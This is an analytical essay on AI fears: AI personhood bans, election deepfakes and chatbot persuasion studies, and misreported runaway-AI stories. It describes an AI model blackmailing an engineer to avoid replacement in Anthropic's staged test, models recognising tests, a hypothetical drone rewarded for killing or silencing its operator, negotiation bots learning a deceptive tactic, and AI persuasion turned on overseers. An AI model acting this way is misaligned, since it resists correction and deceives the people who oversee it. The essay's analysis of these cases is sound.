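Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their results also don't show that fear causes support for bans. They questioned each person once, so someone who already wanted a ban, perhaps out of dislike for technology companies, may have rated the risks higher to match. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement. Agreeing raised the score on all four statements about risk and all three about bans, so this tendency alone would produce some correlation. An experiment could give better evidence of causation, for example by showing people the companion video from Chen and colleagues' study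 and then asking what rules they want.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Idaho's legislature passed House Bill 720 in the spring of 2022, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. The bill rules out personhood for artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. In 2023, North Dakota excluded the same four categories from its legal definition of a person. Utah's House Bill 249, from 2024, bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, land, bodies of water, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

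As these lists suggest, AI was a secondary concern. The laws were largely aimed at the "rights of nature" movement, which wants rivers, lakes and ecosystems to have legal rights that people can defend in court. In Utah the immediate issue was a campaign to win such rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The Idaho law also came before the Google engineer's claims about LaMDA became public, so popular belief in conscious chatbots can hardly have caused it.

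In September 2025, Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican state representative in Ohio, introduced House Bill 469, which covers only AI. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, from marrying a human or another AI, from owning property and from serving as a company's director or manager. Claggett told the Columbus television station NBC4 that he mainly wanted to stop AI from acquiring a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for somebody, rather than to prevent weddings with robots. For Oklahoma's 2026 session, Cody Maynard introduced House Bill 3546, which would also deny AI legal personhood. He argued that a man-made tool should have no more rights than a hammer.

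No claim to legal personhood by or for an AI system is known to have been pending in these states. The closest American case was Stephen Thaler's attempt to have his AI system named as the inventor on patents, which a federal appeals court rejected in 2022. But Thaler wanted to own the patents himself, and state personhood laws don't affect patents, which are a federal matter.

### Who pays when an AI does harm

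Supporters of these laws have a practical argument that doesn't depend on anyone believing AI is conscious. If an AI system were a legal person, its owner might argue that the system was liable for the damage it caused, and an AI with no money could not compensate anyone. A 2017 proposal could have allowed this. The European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

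After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. The fear that companies will blame their AI to avoid liability therefore has some basis, but ordinary law was enough to deal with this case.

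Denying personhood to AI also doesn't settle who is liable for the harm it causes. The Idaho law doesn't assign liability to anyone, so if an AI agent there deleted a customer's records, a court would still have to decide between the developer, the business that used the agent and the employee who set its permissions. The Ohio bill would make owners or users responsible for harm and leave developers liable for defective products. A similar Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, would also stop companies from escaping liability merely by labelling a system as aligned or ethically trained.

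The ban on AI managers may also be useful. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets people set up a limited liability company that software controls, with no human members left. Such a company would be a legal person even in a state that denies personhood to AI.

The declaration that AI is not sentient is unnecessary for assigning liability. Owners can be liable for what a dog does, although most people agree that dogs have feelings, and the same rule could apply to AI whether or not it is conscious. The declaration would only commit the state to one side of an open scientific question.

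There is little sign that any of these measures displaced work on real AI failures. The Idaho and Utah provisions are short and are not known to have crowded out any bill on AI safety. The Ohio and Missouri bills that addressed sentience and marriage also included rules on liability, though the marriage ban made the headlines. The Ohio bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its two-year session ends on 31 December 2026.

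## Election deepfakes: the feared harm and the measured one

Unlike the personhood laws, which guard against a possibility, the laws on election deepfakes respond to something that has happened. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI, usually to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Twenty-eight states have passed laws on AI in political advertising, and most require disclosure rather than ban the material, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Legislators feared that fakes would deceive enough voters to change who won.

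### The forecast for 2024 and the theory under it

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said AI was making it worse. Experts expected deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud to flood that year's American presidential election. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (October 2026) recalls that this "was supposed to be" the first AI election, and gives much the same warning about the midterms.

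The forecast rests on a folk theory with two parts: other people are easily fooled, and a more realistic fake persuades more of them.

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media messages influence other people more than oneself. Any one person may be right about this, but not everyone can be harder to influence than average. Davison also suggested that people act on the belief, for example by supporting censorship of material they are sure would not affect them.

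Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, tested how strongly fear of misinformation is linked to the third-person effect, the tendency to think other people are more easily influenced than oneself. They surveyed two groups of 300 people in Britain and repeated the study with 601 Americans. The third-person effect was the strongest and most reliable predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was, especially when the others were strangers rather than friends and family. A belief that social problems have simple causes and solutions predicted the fear only weakly. People who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation, which is how an availability cascade starts.

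These are correlations, and the two measures overlap, since thinking that strangers will believe anything is already close to thinking that misinformation is dangerous. The surveys also can't show that the fear is wrong. Other research gives some reason to think it is exaggerated, because unreliable news makes up a very small part of what most people read, and people on average find it less plausible than true news.

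The second part of the theory, about realism, does not fit well with the fakes that circulate. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a real video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. In May 2024 a clip in which the British MP Rachael Maskell seemed to call for mass migration to continue spread among right-wing accounts. Its poor quality made it look like an AI fake. Verdict reports that the footage was real but came from a 2015 rally for refugees; the people sharing it had given it a false date.

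### The robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a voice like President Biden's told Democrats to stay home and save their vote for November. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to PolitiFact, the magician said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar to make.

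Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been illegal with a human voice too. New Hampshire also charged him with felony voter suppression, and he said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A jury acquitted him in June 2025.

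The robocall became the standard example of the threat. PolitiFact thinks it stood out partly because nobody repeated the tactic. It is also unclear whether the call stopped anyone from voting, since to be persuaded, a voter had to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote.

### State laws in court

California went further than requiring labels. In September 2024, after Elon Musk shared a parody ad that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, the governor signed two laws. One let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes, and the other required large platforms to remove or label them. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, sued the state. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within weeks, noting that the label it required on satire would have filled Kohls's screen. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, the first because it violated freedom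 of speech and the second because federal law shields platforms from such duties.

Minnesota's law, which makes some election deepfakes a crime, has fared better, but on procedural grounds. In January 2025 a federal judge declined to block it because Kohls's labelled parodies were not at risk of prosecution and his fellow plaintiff had waited too long to sue. The judge also excluded a statement by the state's expert on misinformation, who had used a chatbot to prepare it and had cited nonexistent articles.

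These rulings make it unlikely that a state could ban false AI depictions of candidates outright. American courts protect a good deal of false political speech, and they don't treat it differently when a computer made it.

### What reviewers found when they counted

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out typed messages, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid reprisals. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI to campaign, 19 seemed meant only to improve campaign material.

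Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost to produce without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which found crude fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI fakes in the American election.

Their explanation is that misinformation depends on demand. People accept and pass on claims that fit what they already think, even without a convincing fake, while people who think otherwise won't believe even a very good one. AI makes it easier to produce false material, but not to get anyone to see it.

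This argument is persuasive about single fakes but less so about large numbers of them. Suppose a fake costs $300 without AI and $1 with it. One fake is affordable either way, but a thousand versions cost $300,000 without AI and $1,000 with it. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee and critic of the company, argues that somebody who keeps altering a post slightly will eventually get some versions past the moderators. AI may also help with distribution. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts a case that involved no deepfake video, in which OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets.

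Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that such material had measurably changed the results of those elections or, in a later report, of the United States election, but cautioned that they had too little data to rule it out. They were more worried about confusion over what was real and about deepfakes that stirred up hatred of politicians.

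### The flood arrives in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, estimates that campaigns spent $50,000 on AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements in the 2024 elections. In 2026 it had counted 33 such advertisements, worth about $20 million, by May, 164, worth just under $80 million, by early September, and 220, worth more than $137 million, by October. These are all undercounts, because the project can include only the advertisements it recognizes as AI work.

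Labels became less common as the number of advertisements using AI grew. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48% of these advertisements disclosed the use of AI in May. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that only 31% did by September, and that the unlabelled ones accounted for 78% of the spending. Republican candidates and groups that support them had paid for 80% of the advertisements.

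Some of the deepfakes were false in the way people had feared. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Others showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. But campaigns and political groups that bought airtime made most of them, rather than anonymous foreigners or lone pranksters, so opponents knew whom to blame. Talarico ran a reply in which he walked past television sets playing the attacks, and he labelled another of his advertisements "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

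The predicted flood of AI-made material came two years late, and nobody has yet measured whether these advertisements persuaded anyone or affected the vote. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, wrote ten days before the election that their impact was still unknown.

### Why "no effect" is hard to show

Small influences on elections are hard to detect. If a deepfake shifted the vote by half a percentage point among the people who saw it, researchers would need an experiment comparing about 157,000 people who saw it with as many who did not to detect the shift reliably. An ordinary poll questions about 1,000. Half a point can decide a close race, so a review that finds no measurable effect on results can't rule out one that mattered.

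Researchers also count only the deepfakes they find, and one sent in a private message or used in a phone call in a small town may never reach a database. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* points out that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign publicly scorned data while using it heavily, and that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may stay unknown until 2027 or later.

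A deepfake can also do harm without changing any votes. One expert told PolitiFact that candidates have to spend time answering false stories when they should be putting out their own message. Someone shown saying something vile in a deepfake also has a grievance, even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Better-documented harms

Deepfakes have done their clearest damage outside elections. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Four of the 78 cases in the WIRED collection were also scams, which used videos of politicians. Most victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls whose faces someone has put on naked bodies. These images humiliate them even when nobody believes the images are real.

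Another harm is the "liar's dividend", the benefit dishonest people get when they can dismiss real images or recordings as fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that AI had created a photograph of a crowd greeting Harris at an airport. Chatbots don't help much in settling such disputes. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but Ahmed, who worked on the tests, reports that most couldn't recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

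Congress has acted on one of these harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Congress passed it while states were legislating on election fakes. This counts against the idea that concern about elections displaced action on the deepfakes that most clearly hurt people.

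### A chatbot that argues

Researchers have meanwhile measured how AI can influence voters by talking to them. In an experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Harris or Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that roughly a third of the gain remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where people presumably had weaker opinions, the shift was more than ten points.

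Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two numbers measure different things, since a voter who moves from 10 to 13 on the scale will still vote for the other candidate. Only voters near the middle are likely to switch.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average configuration moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In one of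 the studies, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to the shift on average, although many people expect AI to persuade by studying each voter and finding their weak spot. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence helped far more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values produced smaller shifts. Extra training aimed at persuasion also helped, and it made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as a leading commercial one.

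Models that made more factual claims also made more false ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive configuration would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

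The same group also compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to research issues they had chosen themselves, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Across four experiments, the team collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

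| Who did the persuading | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, so its persuasiveness seems to come mostly from how much it can say. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did, so its effect extends beyond survey answers.

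### Reasons to doubt that it will swing elections

Not every experiment finds that conversation makes a message more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. People would presumably suspect a real campaign's chatbot of bias from the start.

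The larger difficulty is getting voters to talk to the chatbot. The participants in these experiments were paid. If a campaign persuades 2% of voters to have such a conversation, each moves three points, and a third of that shift remains on election day, the average opinion of the whole electorate moves by 0.02 points. In a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots are about facts, such as the date of the vote, rather than whom to choose.

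The audience may grow, however. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative predicts that AI agents will phone voters to win them over. A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit an audience, since it already has users. If it slanted the chatbot's answers, deliberately or through a fault in training, the same small effect would apply to far more people, few of whom would know they were being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with the wrong goals could use the same ability on the people who oversee it. In that case, an alignment failure would help cause a control failure.

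### Did the laws aim at the wrong capability?

State deepfake laws mostly cover fabricated images, sound and video, so they don't apply to a chatbot that argues in text, let alone one that makes only true statements. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI would not do much either. Since 2019, California has barred people from using a bot to influence a vote while misleading voters about whether it is a bot. But the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and they still changed their minds. A rule would have to address what companies train chatbots to do, which Vargiu and Nai suggest requiring companies to disclose.

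It would be unfair to blame legislators for overlooking persuasion by chatbots in early 2024. Voters had just received robocalls in a clone of the president's voice, while the largest experiments on chatbots and voters were not published until December 2025. No bill on chatbot persuasion is known to have been dropped in favor of one on deepfakes, and the growth in AI advertisements in 2026 suggests that the deepfake laws were early rather than pointless.

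The lawmakers' best reply is that 2024 was quiet because prevention worked, and there is some evidence for this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote rather than attack, in order to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. It presents this as an alternative to Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI changes little because fakes were already cheap to make and the hard part is distributing them. If creators hold back because they fear the consequences, removing those consequences could lead to more deception.

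A quiet election could mean that the laws deterred people or that the danger was overstated. The midterms help a little to separate the two explanations. Most states had laws by then, yet AI advertisements multiplied and about two-thirds of them carried no label, though some ran where no rule applied. Disclosure rules therefore did not keep AI out of campaigns or make its use visible. Secret impersonation like the robocall remained rare, and the fine and the FCC's ruling may have helped there. Researchers could test whether state laws deter deceptive fakes by comparing how often the fakes appeared in states with and without a law, before and after each law took effect.

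## Stories of runaway AI that were false or misread

News stories, as well as films, have added to the fear that AI systems will escape control and act against the people who run them. Four widely repeated news stories of this kind were false or misleading, but each started from something real.

### The bots with a secret language

In the summer of 2017 several news sites reported that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) collected the headlines, including "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". According to The Independent, nobody had panicked. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, explained that they ended the chats because they wanted bots that could talk to people.

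Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) describes how the story became exaggerated as it was repeated. Some outlets wrote that Facebook had shut down the program when the researchers had only changed it, and Facebook issued no statement to calm the reaction. On 31 July another of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, criticized the coverage in his own post. Netimperative reported that he acknowledged the idea of bots inventing a language might alarm people outside the field.

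The research had been public since June. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes bots that negotiate in English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private values for them that add up to 10 points. They exchange messages, and then each reports the division they agreed on. If the reports differ, both get nothing. The team collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained the bots to imitate them. The bots were fluent but gave in too easily.

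The team then let the bots practise and rewarded them for the points they won. In slightly simplified form, the rule was:

credit for a word = 0.95^(number of words that came after it) × (points won − average points so far)

If a bot wins 8 points when its average is 5, a word with ten words after it gets a credit of about 1.8, and training makes the bot more likely to use that word in a similar situation. The credit doesn't depend on whether the sentence was good English.

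Bots trained to win points in a negotiation keep using English only as long as it helps them win. Suppose a bot happens to write "ball ball ball" when it wants three balls. A partner that also adjusts after every deal can learn what this means. If the two then make a deal, the phrase becomes more likely next time, and nothing in the training pushes either bot back to full sentences. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots drifted away from human language when the researchers updated both. They solved this by updating only one bot, while the other kept imitating people, and by adding a round of training on human conversations after every four rounds of practice.

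The story had some basis in a small alignment failure. The researchers wanted bots that negotiated well in English, but they rewarded only the negotiating, and the bots' language drifted away from English. The researchers noticed the drift and changed the training, so it was never a control failure.

Even after the fix, the hardest-bargaining bot tended to rephrase the same demand over and over. This worked on its simulated partner but made people walk away, even though walking away earned them nothing. The bot reached a deal in only 57% of its negotiations with people, compared with 77% for the bot that only imitated human negotiators. Its deals were better, averaging 8.0 points against 6.2, but over all its negotiations it scored no more than the imitator (4.6 against 4.7).

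The bots also asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave these up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues, who had not programmed this tactic, call it learning to deceive. "Deceive" may be too strong a word, since a bot can pick up the tactic because it leads to good scores, without any idea of what its partner believes.

### The drone that never flew

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone got points for destroying sites, but a human operator sometimes told it not to. Business 2 Community quoted Hamilton as saying "It killed the operator" because the operator was keeping it from its objective. Defence Connect's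 *Skynet goes rogue* presented this as a test that had taken place.

Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told The War Zone that the service had run no such simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reposted. In it, Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the drone was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he added, but he thought the outcome plausible. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* corrected the site's earlier story.

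The logic of the thought experiment is sound. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. A drone that obeys scores 60. If there is no penalty for killing the operator and silence counts as permission, a drone can score 100 by killing the operator. A penalty of more than 40 points would remove the reason to kill the operator, but the drone could still gain by jamming the radio. It would be safer to award points only for strikes the operator has approved, because the drone would then gain nothing by killing or silencing the operator. The drone would still gain by misleading the operator into approving more strikes.

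This shows what such a scoring rule would reward, but not that any drone would act on it. A drone could learn the tactic by trial and error only if somebody built a simulation that let it destroy its own operator. A system that could plan ahead might not need the practice, so Hamilton's claim that the scenario was "plausible" is easier to defend for more capable systems than for the drones of 2023. Unlike Facebook's bots, whose real behaviour journalists exaggerated, Hamilton's drone didn't exist, so the story is no evidence about how AI behaves.

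### The engineer who did not exist

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 along with a safety report. In one group of tests, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

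The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the new system did not. Anthropic had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other ways to object, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred those.

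Fortune (2025) said at the top of its article that Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. Other outlets were less clear. The Decoder's headline stated that the model had blackmailed an engineer, and Ynetnews' headline, *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators*, replaced the invented engineer with Anthropic's staff, although the article mentioned the fictional company. Anyone who read only these headlines would have thought that a commercial product had threatened a real person.

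Readers could also connect the blackmail with Anthropic's decision to rate the model Level 3 on its four-point risk scale, higher than any earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the rating was largely about help with nuclear and biological weapons, but it too described the emails as about the model's "creators".

### What a staged test can measure

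The 84% is not the chance that an AI assistant will blackmail somebody. That chance depends on two numbers:

rate of blackmail in real use = how often such a situation arises × how often the model resorts to blackmail in it

The test estimates how often an AI assistant resorts to blackmail in one situation, but not how often that situation arises. Suppose that one in a million office assistants ever finds a compromising email while under threat of replacement, with no other way to avoid being replaced. At the rate seen in the test, ten million assistants would then produce about eight cases of blackmail. If the figure were one in a billion, they would most likely produce none. Nobody knows the figure, though it presumably rises as companies give AI agents access to more of their email.

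A staged test can show that a model is capable of something its developers thought they had trained out of it, without predicting how often this will happen in real use. Anthropic did not consider its findings a major new risk, but it acted on them, which is a point in favour of running such tests.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The staff member wanted results visceral enough to make the risk feel real to people who had never thought about it. That is a reasonable aim, but researchers who choose a scenario partly because it is vivid should expect people to remember the scenario and forget that it was staged.

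### Why it happened, and whether it stopped

Later in 2025 Anthropic reported that models from other companies also took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues offered an explanation a year after the original test, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. Kutasov and colleagues think it most likely learned to expect this behavior from science fiction.

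They have some evidence for this. The model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to one character. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large set of such stories and on documents about Anthropic's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

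On X, the company more bluntly blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported. The experiments support this only in part, because a remedy that works doesn't prove what caused the problem. Still, if the explanation is right, a folk theory of rebellious machines may help make itself true, since developers train models on the stories people tell about AI.

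Heise also reported that the problem was now considered solved, because every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the test. That score is weak evidence that the problem was solved in Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, because Anthropic had trained it and its sister model, Sonnet 4.5, on many scenarios built like the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can lower the score without making the model behave better elsewhere, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

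Haiku 4.5 also often wrote that it thought it was in a test. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results from the scenarios to represent real situations and chose not to publish them in full, according to its safety report, quoted by Willison (2025). A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

The more convincing progress came from training that did not resemble the test. In one set of experiments on an older model, about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three staged scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best of these datasets while using about 1/28 as much text. They also improved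 behaviour on a broader set of tests, which is better evidence that the model had changed and not just learned the right answer to one question.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, computer failures hit some of the largest organizations in the United States. One failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collect the official explanations.

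| Organization | Failure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email and office services, 11 November | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic control, 13 November | A flood of data that destabilized old equipment; root cause still under investigation |
| JPMorgan Chase | Payments and online banking, 16 November | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
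| Apple | App Store and other services, 17 November | An internal update |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Classified internal network, 17 November | Scheduled maintenance |

Wilkins (2026), in *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day*, describes a rumour that somebody had planned a global blackout for 17 November. The rumour apparently grew out of a routine test of the national emergency alert system scheduled for that afternoon. Anonymous cryptocurrency accounts warned people that their bank balances would drop to zero, and a Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes speculated about an electromagnetic pulse, a grid shutdown or "an AI takeover".

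Suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial posts about the tech outages, according to *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026). The rest came from accounts that looked genuine.

Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, also thought AI was to blame. On 16 November he told Fox News "I believe that it's the SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Lichtenberg reports that Mullin relied on a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. The contact's theory was that self-repairing, code-writing software might be too much for slower systems to handle. In the same interview Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack.

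Lichtenberg points out that Mullin's account of one change setting off others fits an ordinary software failure better than a rogue machine. But the headline on Lichtenberg's article described readers' bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) presupposes in its title that AI was driving the outages, and reports that they had set off panic buying.

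The administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and the companies said much the same. Microsoft specifically ruled out AI agents. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid. His doubt is reasonable, because the companies have an interest in these explanations. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Microsoft did not specify the purpose of its network fix. If the fix repaired a flaw that AI had found, Microsoft could truthfully deny that AI agents were involved even though AI had played a part. JPMorgan's "software bug" could likewise have come from a coding tool rather than a person. Nobody has produced evidence for either possibility.

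There is better evidence for an indirect connection between AI and the NSA outage. In October AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organizations rushed to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. By his account, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find bugs, not by pursuing a goal of its own or escaping human control.

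In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) concludes that the outages probably aren't connected but that the weaknesses they exposed might be. News attention may explain part of the apparent cluster. After Microsoft's failure and the grounded flights, even trouble signing in to Marriott's website made the national news, which it probably wouldn't have in a quieter week.

It isn't clear how many people blamed AI. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that most people thought outages had become more common, and that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* found that 46% of voters thought the glitches were no coincidence. Those voters may have suspected AI, a foreign government or their own government. They could also point to a real attack, since hackers had breached an unclassified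 CIA system in a separate incident.

### Crying wolf and fire drills

False stories about runaway AI could give even careful readers good reason to dismiss real warnings. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has seriously misbehaved this month, and that news sites would report it 90% of the time if it had. If the sites also run such stories 5% of the time when nothing has happened, seeing one should raise the reader's estimate to 67%. If they run them 30% of the time when nothing has happened, the estimate should rise only to 25%. By 2026 there were real cases to report, including OpenAI's disclosures about its own agents, and a reader who remembered the story about Facebook's bots might well have dismissed them.

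The stories could also get people used to the idea that a machine might follow its instructions in a way nobody wanted. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers some related evidence. In the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that safety testing could prevent harm. Their views on whether humans might lose control of AI did not clearly change.

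The result about society is more reliable than the one about safety testing, because the researchers asked the same question before and after. Their questions about safety testing differed each time, and no comparison group read something harmless for this part of the study, so some of that change may come from the questions. The articles were also serious warnings, not false stories later corrected. A better test would show some people a false story and its correction, then see how they react to a report of a real incident.

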